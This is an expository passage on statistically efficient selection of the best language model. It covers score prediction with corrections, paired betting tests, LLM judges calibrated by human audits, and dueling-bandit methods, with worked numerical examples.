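SELECT-LLM has no stated error rate. The number of labels is set in advance, and an ordinary confidence interval for the models' scores would be wrong because the chosen questions are not a random sample. The adaptive method in the BANKING77 experiment avoids this problem by choosing questions at random within each group.

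### Predicting scores that no one has run

If models tend to fail on the same questions, an evaluator can predict some of their scores instead of measuring them. The scores form a table with a row for each model and a column for each question. *Low-rank factorisation* describes each model and each question with a short list of numbers and predicts a score by multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. In the simplest case, each list has a single number, such as a model's ability or a question's easiness. If this single-number description were exact, the scores in one row and one column would determine the whole table.

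Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2024), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, brought this idea to the choice among language models. They started from UCB-E, a fixed-budget bandit method that Audibert and Bubeck introduced in 2010. For each model, it computes

average score + √(a/n),

where n is the number of questions the model has answered and a is a setting. It then gives the model with the highest total a random question that the model hasn't yet answered. A larger value of a sends more questions to models with few answers.

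The guarantee for UCB-E requires setting the parameter a to a value that depends on the unknown gaps, and the guarantee is very loose. In the running example, it guarantees a 95% chance of success only after about 235,000 answers, over a hundred times the fixed-confidence minimum.

Their second method, UCB-E-LRF, fills in the missing scores by factorisation and averages them as if they were real. To estimate its uncertainty, it repeats the factorisation several times with some of the observed scores left out, and measures how much the predictions vary. It then tests the model with the highest upper bound on the question whose score is hardest to predict.

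In tests on benchmarks such as GSM8K and AlpacaEval, these methods found the best option with 5% to 15% of the evaluations in a full run. UCB-E worked best when the top option was well ahead, and UCB-E-LRF when the leading options were close.

The weakness of UCB-E-LRF is that its predictions for a model can be consistently too high or too low. If a new model is much better at geometry than earlier models, its predicted scores will be too low, and they can stay too low because the method tests weak-looking models less often.

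### Correcting the predictions

PULSE, the method of Tolochinsky and colleagues, uses each new answer to correct the predictions. Suppose A has answered 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and got 164 right, and the factorisation predicts that it will get 660 of the other 800 right. The method picks one of the 800 at random and runs A on it. The correction is the actual score minus the predicted score, multiplied by 800, because the question stands for all 800. The estimate of A's accuracy is then

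(observed total + predicted total + correction) / 1,000.

If the prediction for the chosen question was 0.9 and A gets it right, the correction is 80 and the estimate is 0.904. If A gets it wrong, the correction is −720 and the estimate is 0.104. Each estimate is very noisy, but the average over all 800 possible questions equals A's true accuracy, however bad the predictions are. For example, if A would get 640 of them right, the average correction is 640 − 660 = −20 and the average estimate is 0.804.

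PULSE averages these estimates over all the times it has tested the model, and it usually tests 64 questions at once, which makes each correction less noisy. It also multiplies the predictions by a weight between 0 and 1, based on earlier results. If the predictions have a correlation of ρ with the true scores, the best weight multiplies the variance of each new estimate by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.7 would roughly halve it. When the predictions are useless, a weight near zero gives them almost no effect on the estimate.

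Factorisation and pairing both remove the effect of a question's difficulty. A paired comparison subtracts another model's score on the same question, while PULSE subtracts a prediction based on many models. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) uses a related approach to rank models, estimating a model's missing scores from its competitors' scores.

Tolochinsky and colleagues used results from 4,400 models on six benchmarks with about 21,500 questions. They learned the questions' characteristics from the older half of the models, then looked for the best model among 1,000 of the newer ones. In these tests, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E. A version that treated the predictions as real scores did worse in every test than plain UCB-E, which uses no predictions.

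The theorem behind PULSE gives no useful guarantee for these results, because all the experiments set a to 1, where the theorem's lower limit on the probability of success is below zero. The method also needs a large table of past results for the same questions, which a company with its own new questions won't have.

### Sampling without replacement

When only a benchmark's own questions matter, asking a model each question at most once has a further advantage. After n of N questions, the variance of the average score is

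(σ²/n) × (N − n)/(N − 1).

With a pool of 2,000 questions, a model's standard error after 1,000 answers is about 29% smaller than it would be for an unlimited pool, and after all 2,000 it is zero. The standard error of a paired difference shrinks by the same factor, so the reductions from pairing and from the finite pool multiply.

PULSE samples without replacement, but it loses part of the benefit for models that have answered most of the benchmark, because its average includes the noisy early estimates. If the predictions were useless and σ were 0.4, PULSE's standard error after all 2,000 questions would be about half a percentage point, even though the evaluator would then know the exact score. The plain average would be better for a model that has answered almost every question.

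### From a fixed budget to a stated error rate

The results for SySRs and PULSE assume a fixed budget. SySRs drops a model at the end of each phase even if the evidence against it is weak. Its error rate depends on the gaps and the overlap between the models, which the evaluator doesn't know. A larger budget lowers the error rate, but the evaluator still can't tell what it is.

A fixed-confidence version would drop a model only on strong enough evidence, so it needs a test that allows for repeated checks and unknown overlap. One simple test for right-or-wrong scores uses the gambler from the section on stopping. For each pair of models, say A and B, a gambler starts with $1 and bets that A is better. The gambler's money is multiplied by 1 + λ when only A is right and by 1 − λ when only B is right, where λ is between 0 and 1, and otherwise stays the same. If B is at least as good as A, the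 game is fair or unfavourable to the gambler, so the chance of ever reaching $60 is at most 1 in 60.

The evaluator drops B if the gambler reaches $60, and runs the same test for every other pair in both directions. The best of the four models is tested against three others, so the chance of ever dropping it is at most 3/60, or 5%. This guarantee holds however much the models overlap, even if the covariance is negative. The questions must be a random sample, so several questions about the same passage should count as one.

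The best λ for A against B is (0.08 − 0.04)/(0.08 + 0.04) = 1/3. The evaluator doesn't know this value, but can spread the first dollar evenly over all values of λ from 0 to 1 at a modest cost. The table shows when each model would drop out if the results stayed close to their averages. It assumes that C is right and A is wrong on 5% of questions, and that the same holds for D and A.

| Model | Only A right | Only this model right | Questions before it drops out |
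|---|---|---|---|
| B | 8% | 4% | 810 |
| C | 15% | 5% | 200 |
| D | 25% | 5% | 70 |

A also answers 810 questions, so the test uses about 1,900 answers. Elimination with independent answers needed 5,300 when the noise was known and 8,200 with a guarantee for right-or-wrong scores. At 85 cents an answer, the paired test costs about $5,400 less than the 8,200-answer elimination. If people have to supply the labels, they need to label at most 28% of the questions that only A and B answer.

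On a fixed benchmark, the evaluator can adjust the bets to account for the limited number of questions left. Suppose A leads B by 30 questions and 500 remain. B can win overall only if it gains more than 30 on those 500, an average of more than 0.06 a question. A tie on a question is therefore evidence against B, and the gambler can win a little money on it. The test ends no later than the last question, when the exact scores show which model is better unless they are tied.

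PULSE would need more changes. Its intervals are valid only for a given number of tests of a model, so it would need confidence sequences, which are valid at all times at once, and a stopping rule. Its theorem also assumes a known limit on the noise of the corrections. The evaluator would have to prove such a limit or estimate one safely from the data. The corrections are suitable, because each is unbiased whatever happened before. UCB-E-LRF would be harder to adapt, because it always picks the question whose score is most uncertain. To correct for the selection, the evaluator would have to choose questions at random with known probabilities.

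Ao and colleagues' fixed-confidence procedure already combines shared labels with a stated error rate, but it requires a list of possible probability models that includes the true one. They also tested a rule that needs no such list and works for any scores between 0 and 1, but it labels every case. For a new set of models with right-or-wrong answers, the paired gambler test needs fewer assumptions.

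## Automatic judges corrected by a few human checks

When a judgment applies to only one output, such as whether a reply was polite, a person has to read every output. This is slow and expensive, so evaluators often have a language model grade the outputs instead. Its grade is a *proxy score*, which is cheap but may be biased. An *audit* is a trusted check, usually by a person, of an output that already has a proxy score. Ao and colleagues give one cent as a typical price for a judge's score and 20 cents for a human review. Their method, which uses many proxy scores and few audits to choose a model, first appeared in January 2026, and they rewrote the paper in November.

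### Why judge scores alone can't find the best model

A judge that marks answers right or wrong makes two kinds of mistake. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of right answers that it passes, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. As Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a judge passes this share of the answers from a model with true accuracy θ:

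p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

A judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity gives a score of 66% to a model that is right 60% of the time, and 84% to one that is right 90% of the time. Its scores are too high for models below 75% accuracy and too low for models above it.

If the judge's error rates are the same for every model, the ranking stays the same. The difference between two models' raw scores is then their true gap multiplied by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is called Youden's J. Here J is 0.6, so a true gap of 0.04 shrinks to 0.024, and detecting it takes roughly three times as many answers.

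The ranking can change when the judge's error rates differ between models. For example, a judge may pass long, confident answers too easily, and one model may write more of them. Suppose this happens with B in the running example. The table shows what the judge does with 1,000 answers from each model.

| Model | Passed | Passed but wrong | Failed | Failed but right | Judge's score | True accuracy |
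|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 780 | 20 | 220 | 40 | 78% | 80% |
| B | 820 | 100 | 180 | 40 | 82% | 76% |

The judge's scores put B four points ahead, but B is actually four points behind. Collecting more judge scores only makes the evaluator more certain of the wrong ranking.

Ao and colleagues prove that no procedure can get around this with judge scores alone. Their proof uses two models whose answers the judge scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, but the human score depends on the judge's score differently for each model.

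| | Human score if the judge gives 0 | Human score if the judge gives 1 | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Second model | 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

If the two rows are swapped, the second model becomes the better one, but the judge's scores are still a fair coin toss for each answer from either model. A procedure that uses only these scores must therefore name the first model with the same probability x in both cases. It is wrong with probability 1 − x in the original case and x in the swapped one, and one of these is at least a half. This holds even if the procedure chooses which model to test next and when to stop. In the terms of the lower bound, each judge score adds zero evidence against the swapped case, so the total never reaches the 2.65 units that a 5% error rate requires.

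The theorem allows the judge to have any bias. An evaluator who knew that the bias was the same for every model could rank the models by judge scores alone, but would need audits to know this.

### Why the average of the audited answers is biased

It seems sensible to audit the answers that the judge is most likely to have got wrong, which in the example are the ones it marked as failed. Suppose the evaluator audits 50% of the failed answers and 10% of the passed ones.

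People check 110 failed and 78 passed answers from A and find that 96 of the 188 (51%) are right. They check 90 failed and 82 passed answers from B and find that 92 of the 172 (53%) are right. Both figures are far below the true accuracies because failed answers make up about half of the audited answers but only about a fifth of all answers. B again comes out ahead of A. Auditing more answers under the same rule doesn't help, because the mix stays unrepresentative.

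Ao and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the judge's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evaluator audits every answer that scores above 0.5 and, say, a tenth of the rest. The first model's human scores equal the judge's. The second model's human score is 1 when the judge's score is 0.5 or less, and 1 minus the judge's score otherwise. The true means are 0.5 for the first model and 0.625 for the second, but the averages of the audited answers approach 0.70 and 0.32.

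### Inverse propensity weighting

The remedy is to divide each audited result by the probability with which the evaluator chose it for audit. Survey statisticians have long corrected unequal samples in this way, and the method's name is *inverse propensity weighting*. Ao and colleagues apply it to the judge's errors. For each answer, let F be the judge's score, Y the human score, π the probability of an audit, and A either 1 if the audit took place or 0 if it did not. The corrected score is

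F + (A/π)(Y − F),

and the estimate of a model's true mean is the average of its corrected scores. An answer without an audit contributes only the judge's score.

In the example, the evaluator audits one passed answer in ten, so each passed answer found to be wrong counts as −10. Each failed answer found to be right counts as +2. For B, people find 10 passed answers that are wrong and 20 failed answers that are right, so the correction is −100 + 40 = −60 answers in 1,000, and the estimate is 0.82 − 0.06 = 0.76. For A, they find 2 and 20, so the correction is −20 + 40 = +20, and the estimate is 0.78 + 0.02 = 0.80. Both estimates match the true accuracies.

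The method removes the bias but adds noise, because these counts are averages and real ones would vary. If people happened to find three wrong answers instead of two among A's passed answers, the estimate would fall by one percentage point.

Estimates that combine predictions on every item with a correction from a few labels are called *prediction-powered*. PULSE, described in the previous section, corrects its predicted scores in a similar way. The correction works only if the evaluator decides each audit by a random draw and records the probability of the audit. That probability can depend on the question, the answer and the judge's score, but not on what the human check will find. It must also be above zero for every answer, since otherwise nobody would discover the judge's errors on that answer. Ao and colleagues therefore set a minimum audit probability for every answer, and advise managers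 to apply it within each segment, such as each language or type of customer.

The evaluator can also replace F with a better prediction, fitted to earlier audits. If the judge is nearly useless, its score gets little weight in the fitted prediction. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the evaluator fixes the prediction before the random draw.

### Choosing which answers to audit

The variance of one corrected score is

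Var(Y) + the average of (Y − F)² × (1/π − 1).

The first term is the variance that would remain if people checked every answer. The second is the variance added by checking only some answers, and it depends on the audit rule. For a given average audit rate, the variance is smallest when the audit probability π is proportional to the judge's root mean squared error on answers of that kind. This is Neyman allocation applied to the judge's errors. Ao and colleagues offer this rule, combined with the floor, as an option.

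For right-or-wrong scores, the root mean squared error is the square root of the judge's error rate. In the example, the judge is wrong on about 2.6% of A's passed answers and 18% of its failed ones, so the rule audits A's failed answers about 2.7 times as often. For B, the error rates are 12% and 22%, so the ratio is only about 1.3. The evaluator must estimate these rates from earlier audits, which is another reason for a floor.

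The table shows how much this could save if producing and judging one answer costs 1 and an audit costs 20. The costs in the table come from the lower bound for two models with δ = 0.05, treating the corrected scores as normally distributed with known noise.

| Audit plan | Audit rate, A | Audit rate, B | Least cost of separating A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every answer | 100% | 100% | 47,600 |
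| Random 10% | 10% | 10% | 41,300 |
| Neyman rule, 10% on average | 10% | 10% | 37,900 |
| Random, at the best rate | 17% | 41% | 35,900 |
| Neyman rule, at the best rate | 15% | 40% | 33,100 |

The judge saves at most 30% here. Choosing how many answers to audit matters more than which ones. The Neyman rule on its own saves about 8%, and it would save more if the judge's stated confidence clearly identified its doubtful scores.

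### PP-LUCB step by step

Ao and colleagues combine these corrected scores with LUCB, which tests the leader and its strongest challenger. They call the procedure prediction-powered LUCB, or PP-LUCB.

1. Every model answers one question. The judge scores the answers, and the evaluator audits each with the floor probability.
2. The procedure computes each model's average corrected score and a confidence sequence around it.
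3. If the leader's lower limit is above the upper limits of all the other models, the procedure stops and names the leader.
4. Otherwise, the leader and the rival with the highest upper limit each answer a new question. The judge scores the answers, and the evaluator sets and records an audit probability for each, then makes the random draws.
5. In rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, every model answers one extra question, so that no model goes untested for long. The procedure then returns to step 2.

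Each model's confidence sequence has two parts, one for the judge's average score and one for its average error. With K models, each part is allowed an error rate of δ/(2K), or 0.625% for four models and δ = 0.05. The procedure then names a wrong model at most 5% of the time, however biased the judge is.

Human reviews often arrive late. The November paper keeps the guarantee by widening each model's interval on both sides by the number of pending audits divided by pn, where p is the floor and n is the number of answers from that model. If ten audits are pending for a model with 1,000 answers and the floor is 0.1, its interval widens by 0.1 on each side. Sending out audits faster than reviewers can finish them can delay the decision.

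### Why none of the test runs stopped

The November paper tests PP-LUCB on four models with true means of 0.70, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.50. The judge's average scores for them are 0.58, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.68, so it ranks the best model last. The audit floor is 0.05. After the first round, the evaluator audits 10% of the answers in one half of the cases and 40% in the other half.

None of the 1,000 runs stopped within 2,000 rounds. The corrected estimates were working, since the current leader trailed the best model by an average of 0.069 after 100 rounds and 0.013 after 2,000. Every interval contained the true mean, but after 2,000 rounds the average interval was 11.1 wide, even though scores can only lie between 0 and 1.

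The width comes from the floor. With a floor of p, a single audit can move a corrected score by as much as 1/p in either direction, and the intervals assume that it might. For n answers, the part of the interval that covers the judge's errors is about

± (1/p) × √(2L/n),

where L is a slowly growing logarithm, about 12.4 in this case. Take four models, δ = 0.05, a floor of 0.1 and 10,000 answers from one model. The formula gives 10 × √(24.7/10,000), or about 0.50. The exact rule rounds the variance up to the next power of two, which makes it 0.51, and the part for the judge's average adds 0.03. The interval is therefore the estimate ±0.54, which covers most of the possible scores.

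Under the formula, fewer checks per answer also lead to more checks in total. The table shows when PP-LUCB could separate the top two of four models with a gap of 0.1, if the averages stay close to their true values and the evaluator always audits at the floor rate.

| Audit floor | Judged answers from each top model | Audits of each top model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (every answer) | 26,300 | 26,300 |
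| 0.5 | 62,900 | 31,400 |
| 0.1 | 1,250,000 | 125,000 |

With these intervals, using the judge increases the human work. The Neyman rule can't help, because their width depends on the floor and the number of answers, not on the audits actually done. Ao and colleagues acknowledge that more audits can make the estimate less noisy without narrowing the interval. PP-LUCB is safe, but it needs tighter intervals to be practical.

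### The least noisy estimate and the fastest decision

Tighter intervals would have to be based on the observed results instead of the worst case. The betting tests described earlier do this, but Neyman allocation is no longer the natural choice for them, because it minimizes the variance of an estimate, while the evaluator wants to reach a decision with as few labels as possible. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) shows that these two aims can require very different audits.

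They consider a developer who has updated a model and wants to know whether its accuracy has improved by more than a set tolerance. For each question in a fixed pool, the outcome is 1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. A judge gives a probability for each outcome, and a human label reveals the true one. The test is a gambler who bets that the improvement is larger than the tolerance. Each label multiplies the gambler's money by

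1 + λ(Z − tolerance),

where λ is the size of the bet and Z is the corrected estimate from that one label. To compute Z, take the judge's average prediction for the whole pool, and add the label minus the judge's prediction for that question, divided by how often the test picks the question compared with random sampling.

The guarantee requires that the gambler's money never fall below zero, whatever the label is. The gambler has to bet before knowing which question will come up, so the worst possible label limits the bet on every question.

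On one question, the judge might give a probability of 0.99 that only the new version is right, and 0.005 to each of the other outcomes. Its prediction is then 0.985, but the outcome could still be −1, which is 1.985 lower. On a second question, the judge might give 0.4 to each version being the only one right. Its prediction is then 0, and the outcome can be at most 1 lower. Neyman allocation picks the first question about a sixth as often as the second, because the judge is nearly certain of its outcome. A label of −1 on the first question would therefore lower the estimate about eleven times as much as a label of −1 on the second. The gambler has to keep every bet small enough that such a label wouldn't bankrupt them, even if it never occurs.

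This example uses a pool with equal numbers of the two kinds of question and assumes the judge's probabilities are correct. With a tolerance of 0.05 and a target of $40, the gambler needs about 59 labels with Neyman allocation and about 20 if the test picks questions at random.

SOLD, the method Zhou and colleagues propose, chooses the labeling probabilities that make the gambler's money grow fastest. It picks each question with a probability at least proportional to how far the outcome could fall below the judge's prediction. They proved that, as the error rate goes to 0, no test based on the same corrected estimates needs fewer draws on average. The table shows how many labels other methods needed for each label SOLD needed, at an error rate of 5%. The simulations used judges of varying accuracy. The tests on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, used real model updates, such as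 the change from Llama-3 to Llama-3.1, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge.

| Method | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions, with the judge | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half random | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| Random questions, without the judge | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Neyman allocation was worse than ignoring the judge, and it got worse as the judge improved. In the hardest simulated case, it needed 1,426 labels when the judge was 93.3% accurate and 2,743 when the judge was 99.9% accurate, because a more confident judge leaves more questions that the method almost never labels. SOLD needed 518 labels with the 99.9% accurate judge.

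The advantage was smaller on EVOUNA, a set of answers from question-answering systems that people had marked as right or wrong. The other methods that used the judge to correct the estimate needed on average between 1.28 and 2.75 times as many labels as SOLD. A poor judge can increase the number of labels SOLD needs but doesn't affect its error guarantee. In simulations with a badly overconfident judge, SOLD needed nearly twice as many labels as a version that kept adjusting the judge's probabilities to the labels collected so far.

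Neyman allocation is nearly the fastest design for a decision when the gap is small compared with the noise and the judge is never close to certain. With such a small gap, the best bets are small, so the worst label hardly limits them. Neyman allocation is slower than the fastest design when judges are confident and gaps are clear. An evaluator who doesn't want to compute a special design can pick questions at random and still use the judge's predictions. This took 16% more labels than SOLD in the simulations and 36% more on MMLU-Pro.

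SOLD compares two versions of a model, and its guarantee covers only the questions in the pool. To choose among four models, an evaluator could run SOLD on every pair, as with the paired gambler test in the previous section.

### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

An evaluator with a small budget for human labels could also ignore the judge and simply average the labels. Whether the judge helps depends on its accuracy and on the method of correction. Lee and colleagues use the labels to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, and then solve the formula for p to get

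θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimates, so the method does badly when J is small. The alternative is to add the judge's average score to its average error on the human-labeled answers, as inverse propensity weighting does, and to give the judge's score the weight that minimizes the variance. If the judge is useless, the best weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels. The table compares the methods for the judge in the running example, with human labels on randomly chosen answers and an unlimited number of judge scores.

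| Method | Human labels for A | Human labels for B |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 100 | 100 |
| Correction by the judge's error rates | 48 | 187 |
| Weighted judge score plus average error | 33 | 65 |

All entries in a column give the same precision. For A, J is 0.85 and both corrections save more than half the labels. For B, J is only 0.53, and the first correction needs nearly twice as many labels as using no judge.

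Real judges may be closer to the second case. On a poster, Lee and colleagues report estimates for several judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. None was accurate enough for the correction by error rates to beat human labels alone, though the stronger judges came closer. Zhou and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, showing that a prediction-powered correction can't cut the number of labels by more than half unless the judge is more accurate than the model whose answers it grades. Someone comparing the strongest models available may not have such a judge.

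The correction by error rates has the advantage that it remains valid when the share of right answers differs between the labeled answers and the answers under test, provided that the judge's error rates are the same in both. An evaluator might therefore want to label answers from one model and reuse the estimated error rates for all the others, which would greatly reduce the human labeling needed.

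In the running example, applying the error rates estimated on A to B puts B at (0.82 − 0.10)/0.85, or about 85%. That is five points ahead of A, when B is really four points behind. The corrected comparison is worse than the raw one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same failure in real data, comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro. Mistral Large, one of the judges, had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. A comparison that used one set of error rates for both models ranked the worse model first with high confidence. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and up to 0.6 for the other, the shared correction also ended up more biased than the raw scores. Separate corrections for each model, with a weighted judge score, stayed close to their stated 95% coverage throughout.

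Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before trusting any shared correction. If the confidence interval for the difference in J excludes zero, the error rates differ and each model needs its own labels. An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe, particularly when the models are nearly tied, because even a small remaining bias can then decide the winner.

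## Choosing by head-to-head votes

The methods so far give every answer its own score. People often find it hard to score stories, pictures or advice consistently but easy to say which of two answers they prefer. Chatbot Arena collects these preference votes on answers from two anonymous models. Bandit theorists call such a comparison a *duel*, and choosing which pairs to compare is the *dueling bandit* problem. A *preference matrix* replaces the list of true mean scores and gives the probability that each model wins a duel against each of the others.

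Suppose voters in the running example always prefer a right answer to a wrong one, and toss a coin if both are right or both are wrong. Each model's chance of beating another is then 50% plus half the difference in their accuracies.

| | against A | against B | against C | against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 52% | 55% | 60% |
| B | 48% | | 53% | 58% |
| C | 45% | 47% | | 55% |
| D | 40% | 42% | 45% | |

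Votes like these carry much less information than an answer key. With a key, a δ-correct test of A against B needed at least 390 shared questions. With votes, the minimum is about 3,310 duels, because each duel adds only 0.0008 units of evidence. The random votes on the 88% of questions where the answers are equally good obscure the results on the other 12%. If voters could declare a tie on that 88%, the minimum would fall to 390.

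### Cycles, and two kinds of winner

A *Condorcet winner* is a model that beats every other model more than half the time. The *Borda winner* is the model with the highest average win rate against the others. Preferences are *transitive* if X beats Z whenever X beats Y and Y beats Z. Preferences in the running example are transitive, and A is both the Condorcet and the Borda winner.

The table shows three models with preferences that are not transitive.

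| | against X | against Y | against Z | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | | 60% | 45% | 52.5% |
| Y | 40% | | 80% | 60% |
| Z | 55% | 20% | | 37.5% |

X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so there is no Condorcet winner. Y is the Borda winner because it beats Z so often, although it loses to X.

A fourth model, W, that beats each of the others 52% of the time would be the Condorcet winner, but Y would still be the Borda winner, with an average win rate of 56%. If the evaluator then removes Z, the weakest of the four, Y's average falls to 44% and X becomes the Borda winner with 54%. W remains the Condorcet winner. The Borda winner can therefore depend on which weak models are in the test.

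Cycles can arise when models are good at different things. Suppose coding, writing and math prompts are equally common. If voters rank the models X, Y, Z on coding, Y, Z, X on writing and Z, X, Y on math, then X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two thirds of the prompts.

*Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair, 2026) reports a cycle in Chatbot Arena votes on tasks involving images. Gemini 2.0 Flash beat Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini 2.5 Pro Exp beat every other model in the data, including these three, so it was the Condorcet winner despite the cycle.

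One study examined seven sets of votes on text, images, video and search. All seven had a Condorcet winner, but only three were transitive. Some of the cycles may be due to chance. In a set of eight text-to-image models, the three win rates in one cycle were 52%, 52% and 51%, and even with 1,000 votes for each pair, the standard error would be 1.6 points. The Condorcet winner in that set beat every rival at least 60% of the time, which is much harder to explain by chance.

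### The cheapest way to rule out a model

A model that loses to even one other model can't be the Condorcet winner, so the evaluator can rule out D by showing that it loses to B, without also showing that it loses to A. This may be cheaper if A is expensive to run.

Gharat and colleagues turned this into a lower bound on the cost of any δ-correct procedure, assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. Let p(m, n) be the probability that m beats n, and let c be the price of one answer from a model, so that a duel costs c_m + c_n. The expected cost is at least

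log(1/(4δ)) × Σ 1/αₘ, where αₘ = max over n of kl(p(m, n), 0.5)/(c_m + c_n).

The sum runs over all models except the winner, and the maximum over the opponents that beat m. αₘ is therefore the most evidence against m that can be gathered per dollar. The calculations here use the slightly larger factor kl(δ, 1 − δ), which is 2.65 at δ = 5% and is justified by the earlier argument for δ-correct procedures.

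The formula is simple because each duel provides evidence against only one model. In the hardest alternative to rule out where m is the best, m's win rates against the models that beat it rise to just above 50% and everything else stays the same. Only duels between m and those models provide evidence against this alternative. The numbers of duels needed to rule out the different models therefore add up, and the total is smallest when each losing model is tested only against the opponent that can rule it out in the fewest duels.

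Suppose again that an answer from A costs $4 and one from any other model costs $1. The table shows the cost of one unit of evidence against each losing model.

| Losing model | Opponent | Evidence per duel | Price of a duel | Cost per unit of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | A | 0.0008 | $5 | $6,250 |
| C | A | 0.0050 | $5 | $1,000 |
| C | B | 0.0018 | $2 | $1,110 |
| D | A | 0.0201 | $5 | $250 |
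| D | B | 0.0129 | $2 | $160 |
| D | C | 0.0050 | $2 | $400 |

The cheapest approach is to compare B and C with A, and D with B. The minimum cost at a 5% error rate is about $19,600, compared with $19,900 if every other model is compared with A. The saving is small because most of the money goes on separating A from B, which requires comparing them directly because only A can beat B.

Price matters more if the winner is very expensive. Gharat and colleagues studied three models, here called E, F and G. E beats F 63% of the time and G 65% of the time, and F beats G 60% of the time. F and G cost 1 per answer. If E also costs 1, the best plan uses 57% of the duels for E against F and 43% for E against G. If E costs 4, it uses 37% for E against F, 63% for F against G, and none for E against G.

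According to the formula, the switch happens when E's price passes about 3.5. The plan for a price of 4 needs about 54% more duels than the plan that ignores prices, but costs 4% less. At a price of 19, it costs 33% less.

### Sampling and stopping

DCTAS, by Gharat and colleagues, is a version of Track-and-Stop for duels. It estimates the preference matrix, finds the opponent that should rule out each apparent loser in the fewest duels, and allocates duels to match the resulting shares. It also forces exploration of pairs of models, so that unlucky early results can't make it overlook a useful opponent for long. Gharat and colleagues proved that the number of duels approaches the lower bound as δ goes to 0.

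DCTAS uses a likelihood-ratio test to decide when to stop. The evidence against a model is the sum of N × kl(p̂, 0.5) over the opponents that have won more than half of their duels against it, where N is the number of duels against an opponent and p̂ is the model's observed win rate in those duels. DCTAS stops when the evidence against one model is lower than the evidence against every other model by more than a threshold. For four models and δ = 0.05, the threshold after t duels is about 9 log(1 + log(t/3)) + 29.

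This threshold has a proof but is very cautious. If the results stay close to their averages and all prices are equal, DCTAS needs about 76,600 duels in the running example, 19 times the minimum of 3,970. The gambler test for paired questions, with a target of $60 in each comparison, also works here and needs about 11,400 duels.

Gharat and colleagues ran tests on four sets of Chatbot Arena votes, using an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ and repeating each simulation 100 times. The table gives the average costs, which can be compared only within a column.

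| Method | Text to image | Text | Vision | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCTAS | 2,823 | 21.5 | 77.0 | 1,015 |
| Same method, ignoring prices | 2,931 | 22.8 | 78.9 | 1,079 |
| DCTAS sampling, stopping by confidence intervals | 1,461 | 12.8 | 42.6 | 973 |

Taking prices into account saved 2.4% to 5.9%, but the uncertainty ranges of the two methods overlap on every dataset. Changing the stopping rule cut the cost by 40% to 48% on three of the datasets. Adapted versions of two older approaches, one that spends equally on every pair and one that explores before verifying, cost at least three times as much as DCTAS.

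The confidence-interval rule stops when the winner's interval against every rival lies above 50%. This can conflict with the sampling rule, which may pair a rival with an opponent that can rule it out in fewer duels, leaving few duels between that rival and the winner. A better rule would drop a model as soon as its interval against any opponent lies below 50%.

### Finding the right opponent

The lower bound leaves out the duels needed to find each model's best opponent. These matter less as δ shrinks, but there can be many of them at ordinary error rates. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026) quantified them in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*. Suppose a weak model loses clearly to s of K opponents, with a win rate of 1/2 − Δ against each. Finding one of these opponents takes on the order of K/(sΔ²) duels, and confirming the loss takes on the order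 of log(1/δ)/Δ².

Suppose a model loses 80% of its duels against one of its 100 opponents and is nearly tied with the rest. Confirming the loss takes roughly 33 duels at a 5% error rate, but finding that opponent takes roughly 1,100. If ten opponents beat it as clearly, finding one takes about 110. With only four models the search takes few duels, so the rule of using the opponent that can eliminate a model in the fewest duels is most useful for small pools or very strict error rates.

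If prices are equal and the winner is also every other model's strongest opponent, there is no need to search for opponents. The winner is every other model's strongest opponent under *strong transitivity*, which requires that if X usually beats Y and Y usually beats Z, X's win rate against Z is at least as high as both X's against Y and Y's against Z. None of the seven datasets satisfied strong transitivity.

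### Putting the models on one scale

Another way to save duels is to assume that preferences follow a simple pattern. The *Bradley–Terry model*, published in 1952, gives each arm a score r and sets the probability that i beats j to

1/(1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))).

A lead of 0.4 gives a win rate of about 60%.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Simulation Experiment for Large Language Model Policy Optimization*, used this model to choose among policies, which are combinations of a system prompt, safety rules and settings such as randomness. They describe each policy by a list of features and assume that its score is a weighted sum of them, with the same weights for every policy. Each duel then helps estimate the weights, and therefore the scores of all the policies.

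In a simulation with 32 policies, six features and 496 possible pairs, LLM-PO stopped after an average of 6,542 comparisons. The other methods also used the Bradley–Terry model but needed about 15,000 to 23,000 comparisons.

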